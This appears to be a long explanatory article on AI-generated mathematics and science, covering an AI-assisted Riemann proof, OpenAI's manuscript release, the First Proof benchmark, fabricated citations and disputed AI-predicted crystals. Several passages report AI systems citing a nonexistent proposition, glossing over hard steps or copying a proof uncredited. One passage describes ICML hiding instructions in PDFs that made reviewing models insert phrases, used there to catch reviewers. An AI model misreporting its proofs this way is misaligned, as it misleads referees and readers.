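Others disputed the proof itself. Jennifer Nielsen, who says she is a graduate student in physics, claimed on the day of the announcement to have found a potentially fatal flaw. She repeated the claim in a preprint on November 23, and accounts with large followings spread it, as Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* describes. There is less to dispute in a machine-checked proof than in an ordinary one, because a confusing step does not matter if the checker accepts it. A critic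 has to find fault with the formal statement, the axioms or the checkers. The reviewers had already examined all three, and anyone with a powerful computer and a few hours could repeat most of that work. Most of the people who shared Nielsen's posts could not judge either side's argument, so they had to decide whom to trust.

### Tao's five stages

Three months before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao warned that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. The warning appears in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In the essay, Tao asks what mathematicians want when they say they want to solve problems, and he revises his answer whenever it would allow an outcome nobody wants.

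Rewarding only the number of problems solved would also reward wrong proofs, so somebody has to verify each proof. Verified proofs may be unreadable, so somebody has to write them up clearly. A clear proof contributes little until other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, the important results should enter the textbooks in their natural generality, with what Tao calls the right proof instead of the first one. The stages are generation, verification, exposition, acceptance and what he calls canonicalisation.

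AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages in many cases, but the last two depend on people. Referees are volunteers, and agreement on how to teach a subject forms slowly, so proofs can pile up at these stages. Tao points to the archive of Erdős problems, where dozens of AI-generated proofs were waiting for an expert willing to vouch for them. Some of the people who submitted them had said they were not qualified to vouch for them. He calls the backlog "proof indigestion", and wants the profession to give less credit for proving something first and more for digestion, meaning exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalisation.

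Before AI, finding a proof usually advanced a subject in other ways too, as the solver learned a technique, students took it up, and somebody wrote a textbook. Mathematicians could therefore use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of overall progress. Tao worries that this measure will fail once companies aim at it directly. William Thurston, also a Fields medalist, took a similar view of the purpose of mathematics in a 1994 essay. He wrote that the measure of mathematicians' success is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics, and that they are not trying to meet a quota of theorems and proofs.

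The essay also discusses why AI-written proofs are hard to learn from. They often dwell on trivial steps, pass quickly over the new ideas, and rarely place a result among earlier ones. More polish can make this worse by presenting every step as equally easy. A person who struggled with a step usually leaves traces that show the reader where to slow down, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Tao learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his difficult papers. The false starts are missing too. Superinteressante describes how human authors learn which steps matter by trying approaches that fail, and write with that knowledge. Tao calls this surrounding knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof.

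AI systems can write acceptable expositions. Tao cites the second batch of First Proof, a test in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never posted online. Experts refereed the answers of four AI systems for correctness and writing quality. For seven of the ten problems, at least one answer was flawless or needed only minor revisions.

Tao proposes, as a rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result if they cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it with correct attribution. He also proposes that mathematicians regard a proof no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has checked it. By his own account, Alpöge could not have given such a talk on November 20.

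### Two weeks of digestion

Within 24 hours of the release, at least ten accounts of the basic ideas appeared. Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb, estimates in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that they covered 15 to 20 per cent of the proof. The rest depended on the exact construction of one complicated object, the "theta tower", which his team had to work through layer by layer. Several dozen AI agents worked on it for four days, and mathematicians had to send them hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost.

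On November 25, five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original 17.4 million, and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. By the end of the month, two full accounts in ordinary mathematical language had appeared, one of 1,155 pages by Bartosz Naskręcki and another of 1,687 pages. The mathematician Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London had expected a joint effort to produce something under 10,000 pages, perhaps under 1,000. Early in December, Slijepčević said versions of 500 to 1,000 pages already existed.

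Twelve days after the release, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page note titled *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes its main result, the fourth-power criterion. Holtz defines a weighted sum over primes that picks out the inert ones, which still do not factor after one adds a particular square root to the whole numbers. With √−1, for example, 3 is inert but 5 is not, because 5 = (2 + √−1)(2 − √−1). She evaluates the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256, … and multiplies the value at j⁴ by 4j³, which for large j is about the distance to the next fourth power. The samples can therefore stand in for the whole range.

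Holtz proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if the total of these samples stays below a certain ceiling, because a zero in the wrong place would make the total rise above it. She uses only results that mathematicians had published before November 20. She does not prove that the total stays below the ceiling, which is the hardest part of the argument and needs the chain of theta lifts. A reader who follows every line of her note must still rely on Lean for that part.

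Mathematicians have also learned something from the proof beyond the hypothesis. In a footnote to his note, Alpöge suggested a new proof of Weil II, Pierre Deligne's theorem about the size of certain numbers that arise in counting solutions of equations over finite number systems. Somebody uploaded an AI-written account of the idea to the website Hexagon. Zhang (2026), in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II*, found that account poorly polished and rewrote it for human readers, claiming no originality. Mathematicians already had three proofs of the theorem, and Zhang's note adds a fourth, whose analytic core is elementary.

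The speed owed a lot to AI, which did much of the translating and shortening. Holtz wrote her note with help from ChatGPT. It also helped that the proof had a human author. The Algorithmic Bridge reports Tao's remark that people at least had somebody to consult. But the use of AI makes the accounts harder to rely on. No independent person has fully reviewed either of the long expositions. When Kevin Buzzard read an AI-written account, he missed a false claim that a formalisation tool then caught, which suggests that a fluent text can mislead an expert.

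Slijepčević says that mathematicians now understand the key elements well, but that a professional would probably need several years to check the whole proof by reading it. Mathematicians therefore came to understand the main ideas one or two weeks after the certificate, and no one has yet read all of the proof. Formal recognition will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize.

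### Yang–Mills and Navier–Stokes

OpenAI was more cautious with a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate with the theory by averaging over every configuration of a field, but mathematicians had not shown that this average has an exact meaning in continuous four-dimensional space-time. They could define it on a grid of points, but it was hard to show that the results approach a limit as the grid gets finer. On October 26, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof, found by AI, that the theory exists as a precise mathematical object.

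This is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November. OpenAI at first withheld the 1,147-page written proof while five outside experts examined it. They accepted it in November. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), also said that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

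The Riemann proof had a similar problem. According to Slijepčević, some key steps use results of two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić. The Lean code did not mention this, and people learned it only by interpreting the argument. A proof checker does not track where ideas come from, so it cannot detect missing credit. According to Conrad, Masullo had kept his work away from AI partly because he feared that a model might produce a proof without giving due credit.

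Mathematicians took longer to understand the Navier–Stokes paper. In late September they still found it very hard to read. In late October, about seven weeks after its release, the mathematician Scott Armstrong reported that specialists had grasped its main ideas. The checking was still unfinished, because the same month Bastounis and colleagues showed that the paper and its Lean code contain different proofs. Other long proofs have been condensed in a similar time. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page.

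### What the delay costs

Understanding the main ideas of these proofs took weeks, and understanding the details took much longer. For some purposes the delay doesn't matter. Mathematicians have proved large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof also covers. For example, Gary Miller had to assume it to show that his fast 1976 test for prime numbers always gives the right answer. Now that the hypothesis is proved, people can rely on these results without knowing how a theta lift works.

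The loss is greater for people who wanted the proof for its ideas. Almost nobody doubted the hypothesis, but mathematicians prize it partly because they expected a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, as Tao explained in March, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the released proof "doesn't answer it at all". *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, quotes Tao comparing what Alpöge and Claude did to "strip-mining the landscape", which yields all the fruits but leaves the land barren.

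The proof Alpöge released led to further work within two weeks. There was a new proof of Deligne's theorem, and on November 29 the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. An independent check the next day confirmed that Axiom Math's code compiles, but the code assumes three outside theorems, and somebody still has to confirm that it states them correctly. If Alpöge had followed Tao's rule strictly and kept the proof until he could lecture on it, none of this work could have started. The rule might still be right for journals, where publication is supposed to mean that somebody vouches for the argument.

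The Riemann proof is also close to a best case for getting a proof understood. It settled the most famous open problem in mathematics, so Anthropic, AI start-ups and number theorists on several continents dropped other work to read it, and they could ask its author questions. An equally tangled proof of a theorem that 20 people care about would get far less help. Early readers also had extra work because Alpöge posted the code without cleaning it up, which he later admitted he could have done.

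Alpöge expects that most of his argument will turn out to be unnecessary. Slijepčević agrees, and says mathematicians accept that this is not the "proof from the Book", their name for a proof so elegant that it shows why a statement is true. Several very different partial proofs of the Riemann hypothesis already exist, some of them elegant, but each has a gap that nobody has been able to fill. His group is now searching the Claude proof for ideas that might fill one of these gaps.

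## Hundreds of AI-written papers and too few reviewers

The Riemann proof attracted so many readers that mathematicians could follow its main ideas within two weeks. On October 6, 2026, six weeks before that proof, OpenAI had released 722 other mathematics manuscripts, most of which will go unread for much longer. The manuscripts, written by the unreleased model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, report solutions or partial progress on open problems in fields from number theory to statistical physics. OpenAI sorted them into 372 families, each built around a main result, some with companion papers or alternative proofs.

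The manuscripts took little prompting or computing to produce. OpenAI posed the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

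On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. One had a sign error that broke an argument, and the other two depended on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, which cites the website Retraction Watch. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit had found the problems.

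A Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, but only about 42% of the main results had one at release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The share was lower in some fields. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found seven that seemed relevant to him, only one of which had been formally verified.

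### How long the reading would take

Refereeing all 722 manuscripts in the release would take 28,880 hours if each needed 40 hours, which I assume is roughly one working week for a paper in the referee's own field. That is about 16 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. If Lean covered 42% of the manuscripts and referees skipped the arguments in those, about 16,750 hours would remain.

A test of AI-written proofs in June, described below, suggests a lower figure. Thirty referees spent two days on 39 proofs of at most 12 pages. Assuming eight-hour days, that is 480 hours, or about 12 hours per proof across all its readers. At that rate OpenAI's manuscripts would take about 8,900 hours. But the organisers of the test had picked problems with short known solutions and recruited the right experts in advance. Nobody has done either for the October release, and a topologist, for example,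 usually cannot referee a paper on operator algebras.

Even choosing what to read takes time. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut told The Verge that going through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts was overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had looked at cited other people's work better than earlier AI papers did.

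Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs without Lean code to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the model's failures. These would greatly help referees judge how much to trust its proofs. A model that claims a proof only when it has one deserves more trust than a model that claims 4,000 proofs, of which its owner publishes the best 372. The release does not show which of these OpenAI's model resembles.

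OpenAI had asked an independent panel of mathematicians how to release such work. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the panel recommended publishing promptly and disclosing the model, the prompts and the computing used, and it advised companies against turning breakthroughs into marketing. OpenAI published average computing figures and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but withheld the prompts. Some people objected to the scale of the release. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked a new era for mathematics.

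### First Proof

First Proof, the test whose second round Tao cited, began informally in February 2026. *First Proof* (2026) set ten questions with unpublished answers. The organisers posted the answers online in encrypted form and gave anyone a week to work on the questions. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that entrants together solved at least six of the ten.

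The organisers could not tell how much of the work AI had done on its own. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* explains that the company passed answers back and forth between its model and ChatGPT for checking and style, and that for some problems people chose the best of several attempts. Some answers were also nearly impossible to check. The project had no referees at the time, only a message board where mathematicians could discuss the answers.

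So the organisers ran the second round, in early summer, much more strictly, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. Contributors supplied ten problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and a human expert refereed each proof first. The organisers ran four AI systems on their own cloud account, with 24 hours and no human help. They labelled the solutions with random animal names so that referees could not tell which system had written each one. At least two experts read each solution and rated it essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection.

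Referees had trouble deciding when a gap was minor. The organisers told them to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. If so, the solution passed with minor revisions. A correct, comprehensible solution got at least that grade even if it was badly written or lacked citations, so a pass did not mean that a journal would have accepted the paper.

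The passing solutions covered seven problems. One proved a result about a randomly disturbed heat equation in a new way, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem set by Larry Guth of MIT. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro still submitted a proof, which quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. That paper exists but contains no such statement, as all three referees noticed.

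This kind of fault makes AI proofs slow to check. Abouzaid and colleagues also found the unevenness that Tao describes, and the proofs sometimes replaced the hardest step with a remark that "standard arguments" would do. A referee then has to work out whether the missing step is easy, hard or false. On a probability problem, two systems based their proofs on lemmas that did not appear in the papers they cited, which a reader who trusted the citations would have missed. A slightly weaker version of one of those lemmas would have settled a form of an open conjecture.

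Correct proofs could have problems too. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One copied some of his passages line by line, including his letter labels, without citing him. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

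The third round, in October, penalized systems for wasting referees' time. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a system that submitted nothing for a problem got zero, so a wrong proof scored lower than no proof. Thirty reviewers met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University to grade five systems. A score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, which allowed for small, easily corrected errors.

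First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls several AI models many times, solved nine of ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, with a single query per problem, solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, solved none and cost about $2,000. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

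*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined most often, leaving five problems blank and solving three of the other five. A referee would have read two wrong proofs from Siege and three from Astra, but Astra would have provided four more correct ones. Reviewers would benefit a lot from a system that declines when its proof would be wrong, but Siege was not good at this on this small sample.

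The jump from seven solved problems to ten is hard to interpret. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against pooling the rounds because the problems and the scoring changed. It also notes that the earlier figure of seven combined the results of four systems, so it is not the score of any single system.

### Fabricated references

Outside mathematics, reviewers rarely have a tool like Lean, and they also have more to read. Nature expects the most popular preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, to receive more than 900,000 papers in 2026. That is 25% more than in 2025 and about twice the number in 2022, according to 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026). The count includes duplicates of papers posted on several servers, and AI is only one possible cause of the growth.

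References to papers that do not exist are the best-measured sign of careless AI use. In an audit published in The Lancet in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined 2.5 million papers that appeared between January 2023 and February 2026 in PubMed Central's open-access collection, a US government archive of biomedical research. Among 97.1 million verified references, they found 4,046 fabricated ones, in 2,810 papers. Business Standard's *Audit finds 3,000 biomedical papers with fake citations amid AI surge* reports that the rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026, climbing most steeply from mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread.

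The timing suggests that AI tools are responsible, though the audit could not show how any paper was written. The share of papers affected is still small, about one in 900. But one paper had 18 fake references out of 30, and other papers, including systematic reviews that inform patient care, already cite some of the affected work. Anyone can check whether a reference exists by looking it up. Authors, referees and editors all let the fake ones through, so it is doubtful that they checked things that are harder to verify.

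An audit of this type would also miss ChatGPT's citation of Guth, because the paper it named is real. To catch that, somebody has to open the paper and know what to look for. The audit's error rate is therefore a lower limit on the share of references that don't support what authors claim.

Peer review may change papers less than people assume. Ruslan Rust, a neuroscientist at the University of Southern California, and colleagues used AI to compare about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their peer-reviewed versions. The main conclusions changed substantially in only 10% of the papers and slightly in half. When conclusions changed, they more often became more cautious than less cautious. The comparison covered only the abstracts of preprints that a journal later accepted, so it doesn't show how many bad papers reviewers kept out.

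The harm from an unreviewed error also depends on the field. Paul Ginsparg, the founder of the preprint server arXiv, said that a crazy theory of cosmology would do no lasting harm if it leaked out. A doctor who follows a clinical guideline based on an invented trial might do lasting harm to patients.

### What AI reviewers catch

AI systems can also sometimes find errors that reviewers missed. In 2024 a paper in the journal Chemosphere reported worrying levels of flame retardant in black plastic kitchen utensils. The paper multiplied a safety limit of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight by 60 kilograms and got 42,000 instead of 420,000, so the estimated exposure looked close to the limit when it was less than a tenth of it. The chemist Joe Schwarcz noticed the error after publication. OpenAI's o1 model then found it too when a user asked it to check the paper's arithmetic, which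 the journal's reviewers could have done in minutes.

Most errors in research are less clear-cut. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a set of open language models, includes a test in which a model reads the full source of an arXiv preprint and lists its problems. The answer key has 717 issues. Almost a third are overclaims, which go beyond what the paper shows. Others are steps that don't follow. For example, one lemma concluded that a sequence of functions and their slopes converge, but the results it cited guarantee only that the functions converge.

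The test's answer key is built from corrections in later versions of the preprints, so it contains only errors that somebody has already found. The test does not penalise extra reports, since some may be real errors that nobody has noticed. It therefore measures how many known errors a model catches, but not how often the model raises a false alarm. GPT-6 Astra listed about 15 issues per paper, while the other models listed between two and seven, but a referee could not learn from the test how many of the 15 were worth reading.

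*SnapJudge* (2026) gives some evidence on false alarms. It had GPT-5.6 Sol score the severity of the worst flaw in each of 30 proofs from papers withdrawn from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had pointed out a flaw in 17 of the proofs and described the other 13 as correct. In a random pair of one flawed and one sound proof, the flawed one gets the worse score with probability 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Such a tool can help an editor decide which papers to send to a careful referee first. It would be a poor way to reject any one paper, because it ranks about one pair in five wrongly and the sample is small.

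*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the errors that referees found in the second round of First Proof to test AI proof-checkers. It includes only solutions on which the referees agreed, and it drops every solution from the weakest system, whose proofs each contained many errors. This makes the scoring cleaner, but it removes the borderline proofs on which a second opinion would be most useful.

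### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett gave a reason to worry even if AI reviewers improve until they catch nearly everything. Their 2024 article in Nature, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, sorts scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. As an "oracle", AI reads the literature and suggests hypotheses. As a "surrogate", it stands in for data that are hard to collect, such as the answers of human participants. As a "quant", it analyses data too large or complex for people, and as an "arbiter", it judges papers and grant applications.

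People often mistake knowledge they can look up, such as how a zip works, for knowledge they already have. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who trust an AI tool can make the same mistake in three ways. They may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, because the tool predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. And they may think the tool is neutral, although its training data and its makers' choices reflect particular points of view.

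If many scientists rely on similar tools, the authors add, research becomes a monoculture, like a region that plants a single crop. This is risky in peer review, where three referees with different training tend to miss different things. If all three paste the paper into the same model, they are likely to miss the same things, and the editor receives three reports that agree.

The article makes an argument and reports no experiment, so it does not show how common these illusions are. The First Proof results give it some support, because a reader can easily feel they have followed a proof that glosses over its hardest steps. Lean is a partial exception, because a mathematician who accepts a theorem because it has a formal proof usually knows that they have not understood it, as Alpöge did in November.

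One argument for using AI in review is that reviewers were already failing at tasks that machines do well. No group of people would look up 97 million references or compare 73,000 preprints with their published versions. A referee who does not have to hunt for arithmetic errors and fake citations has more time to judge whether the main idea works. Messeri and Crockett's worry applies when the referee leaves that judgment to the tool too and signs the report.

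As a rough rule, referees can most safely give a tool the checks whose results a person can confirm at a glance, such as a missing reference or a multiplication error. If a tool reports that a paper's conclusion is sound, the referee can confirm this only by doing the review, which a tired referee with several papers due will be tempted to skip.

### New rules

Preprint servers and conferences have mostly responded by holding authors and reviewers responsible for what they submit. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. AI had made review articles easy to write, and arXiv's moderators were receiving hundreds a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a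 one-year ban for authors whose papers contain invented references or other indisputable evidence that they did not check an AI system's output.

Topaz and colleagues want publishers to verify the references in every submitted paper and in papers they have already published. This would move the check from millions of readers to one automated step, at little cost.

Conferences have found it harder to regulate reviewers. ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, had one policy that barred reviewers from using language models and another that let them use a model to help understand a paper and polish a review. To detect violations of the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the papers' PDF files that told any model reading them to include particular phrases in its review. In March 2026 they rejected 497 papers because each had an author who, as a reviewer, had agreed to the ban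 and broken it. This method caught reviewers who uploaded the file and pasted the answer back without noticing the odd phrases, but it would have missed anyone who rewrote the model's report in their own words.

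## Predicted crystals and proteins, which only experiments can confirm

Researchers can confirm a predicted crystal only by trying to make it, whereas a reader can look up a reference and a computer can check a formal proof. In November 2023 the AI laboratory Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) described 380,000 of these as stable materials that could power future technologies. On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that its robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 new materials in 17 days.

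Chemists disputed both announcements within months. AlphaFold, an earlier DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, was accepted more readily, largely because biologists had spent decades building a way to check such predictions.

### What "stable" means

DeepMind called a crystal stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Suppose a compound XY has 0.5 electronvolts (eV) less energy per atom than the separate elements X and Y. The four atoms of a proposed compound X₃Y could instead form one unit of XY and two leftover atoms of X, with an average energy of −0.25 eV per atom. X₃Y is stable if its energy is −0.30 eV per atom, but at −0.20 it can lower its energy by breaking up into XY and X. The lowest energies that any mixture can reach form a boundary called the convex hull, and stable compounds lie on it.

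Stability therefore depends on which competing structures somebody has already calculated. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that all 2.2 million of GNoME's structures were stable compared with the compounds in earlier databases, but only 381,000 were still on the hull once the new structures were also compared with one another. They expected later discoveries to displace some of these too, just as GNoME had displaced at least 5,000 entries in older databases.

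GNoME generates more than a billion candidate crystals by swapping some of the elements in known ones. A neural network estimates the energy of each candidate, and the most promising are checked with density functional theory (DFT), a slower and more accurate way of approximating a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics. The network then trains on the DFT results before the next round. Over six rounds, the share of selected candidates that DFT found stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. This made the search much more efficient, but the percentage measures how well the network predicts DFT results, which are themselves calculations.

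The experimental support was more limited. Merchant and colleagues found that 736 of GNoME's structures matched crystals that other scientists had made independently, so the method can find real compounds. But crystal databases leave out failed attempts, so the matches cannot show how many of the remaining 380,000 structures could not be made in a laboratory.

DFT energies also describe a crystal at absolute zero, whereas chemists usually make such compounds in a furnace, where heat favours disorder. In a disordered crystal, the sites still form a regular pattern, but two similar elements are spread randomly over one kind of site. One GNoME prediction, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium on separate sites, although both are rare-earth metals with the same charge and nearly the same size.

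A rough estimate shows why that is doubtful. Mixing two elements evenly lowers the free energy, which determines the most stable arrangement at a given temperature, by kT ln 2 per shared site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 °C that is 0.076 eV. Two of every five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are terbium or samarium, so the reduction averages about 0.030 eV per atom. The ordered arrangement is favored only if disordering it raises the energy by more than that.

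*Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) gives DFT estimates of this energy for 23 GNoME entries and 10 experimentally known crystals. The median was 0.0001 eV per atom for the GNoME entries and 0.036 eV per atom for the known crystals. In 18 of the 23 GNoME entries, the different orderings were interchangeable even below room temperature. The 23 had already failed a plausibility test and contained pairs of similar elements, so they are probably worse than the database as a whole.

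### What two chemists found in GNoME

Two experienced chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, checked GNoME by reading its entries. They looked at the first 250 of 2,047 entries in a public showcase, then at ten drawn at random from the full list of 384,870 (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*).

They traced all ten to structure types already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of known crystals. The GNoME versions usually had lower symmetry because the calculation had put similar elements on separate sites. The same pattern appeared across the whole list. The four most common symmetry types among the predictions all lack a centre of symmetry and account for about a third of the entries. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks a centre of symmetry,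 and it accounts for about 1% of structures.

Other entries were impractical. More than 18,000 contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities, and another 23,529 contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these entries make up almost 11% of the list. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "materials", which chemists usually reserve for compounds with a demonstrated use. They had not yet found a strikingly novel compound, though they thought there must be some. They judged the underlying approach sound.

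Ten entries is a small sample. If a quarter of the list had entirely new structure types, a random ten would miss all of them about one time in 18. A compound can also be new without having a new structure type, and DeepMind's reply is roughly that. According to La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor de que la IA*, the company says it checked every compound for novelty. It argues that it makes no sense to dismiss a structure for looking familiar, because many useful materials, from phone parts to sunscreen, came from swapping a single atom.

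That answers the complaint about familiarity well, but it doesn't deal with disorder. If terbium and samarium mix, the predicted crystal does not form, and the compound that does form may be an obvious variant of a known one. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) reports a machine-learning estimate that 80–84% of GNoME's compounds would be disordered. For GNoME's three-element compounds the figure was 59–65%, against 35–39% in the rival database Alexandria, whose developers made the comparison. Even at 84%, about 61,000 of GNoME's stable predictions would be ordered, more than the 48,000 stable crystals that databases held before GNoME. The estimate does not show whether those 61,000 would form in a furnace.

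### The A-Lab claim

A-Lab was meant to speed up making the compounds, which is the slow part. Its targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and the team cross-checked them against DeepMind's calculations. Language models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and measured the products by X-ray diffraction. If a recipe failed, another program proposed a new one.

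In X-ray diffraction, a crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, producing a pattern of peaks. An analyst adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. In A-Lab, machine-learning programs did this. A synthesis counted as successful if the target material made up more than half of the sample.

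Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised problems with the analysis on X soon after publication. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then joined him for a full review, published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It covered 43 reported products, of which A-Lab had classed 36 as successes and seven as partial successes. The reviewers found at least one serious error in 35 of the 36 successes. In 24, there was no evidence for the predicted ordering of the atoms, and a disordered version was already known. In 18, the model fitted the measured pattern very badly. In eight, the structure used in the analysis was not the one predicted. Three compounds were already in the ICSD. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

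Mg₃NiO₄ is an example of their reasoning. The prediction puts magnesium and nickel on separate sites, which would produce an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees, but A-Lab's pattern had no such peak. The simplest alternative is a blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. The repeating unit of pure magnesium oxide is 4.214 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and that of nickel oxide is 4.172. A blend with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms should be a quarter of the way from the magnesium oxide width to the nickel oxide width, at 4.203, which matches A-Lab's sample.

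Five other products appeared to be known relatives of Naples yellow, a lead antimony pigment that people have used since ancient Egypt.

Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measured patterns from published images, and they did not call their own fits definitive. They argued that anyone who reports a new material must first rule out known materials that explain the data equally well. They did not claim that the predicted compounds are impossible to make.

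Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as accepting that a human could do "a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

The team later corrected the paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). They now report 36 successes from 57 targets instead of 41 from 58, and call four further cases inconclusive. They now describe the targets as new to the lab, meaning absent from the data used to train its recipe-writing programs, and acknowledge that the same or closely related compositions had already been reported for many of them. They also state that a partly disordered version of a target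 counts as a success. They maintain that in all 36 cases the measured pattern fits only if the target is included.

By the team's definition, a robot made 36 of the compounds it set out to make, which is an achievement in automation. But the correction doesn't settle whether anyone had made these materials before, which is what Leeman and colleagues were asking.

### Trying 34 predictions in a furnace

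In November 2026 the University of Florida physicists Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues published *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, a test with a stricter definition of success. They counted a prediction as correct only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They chose 34 three-element compounds from the Materials Project and two similar databases, OQMD and Alexandria, but not from GNoME's own list. They melted the elements together with an electric arc under argon, reheated some samples for a week at 1,000 °C, and examined the results by X-ray diffraction.

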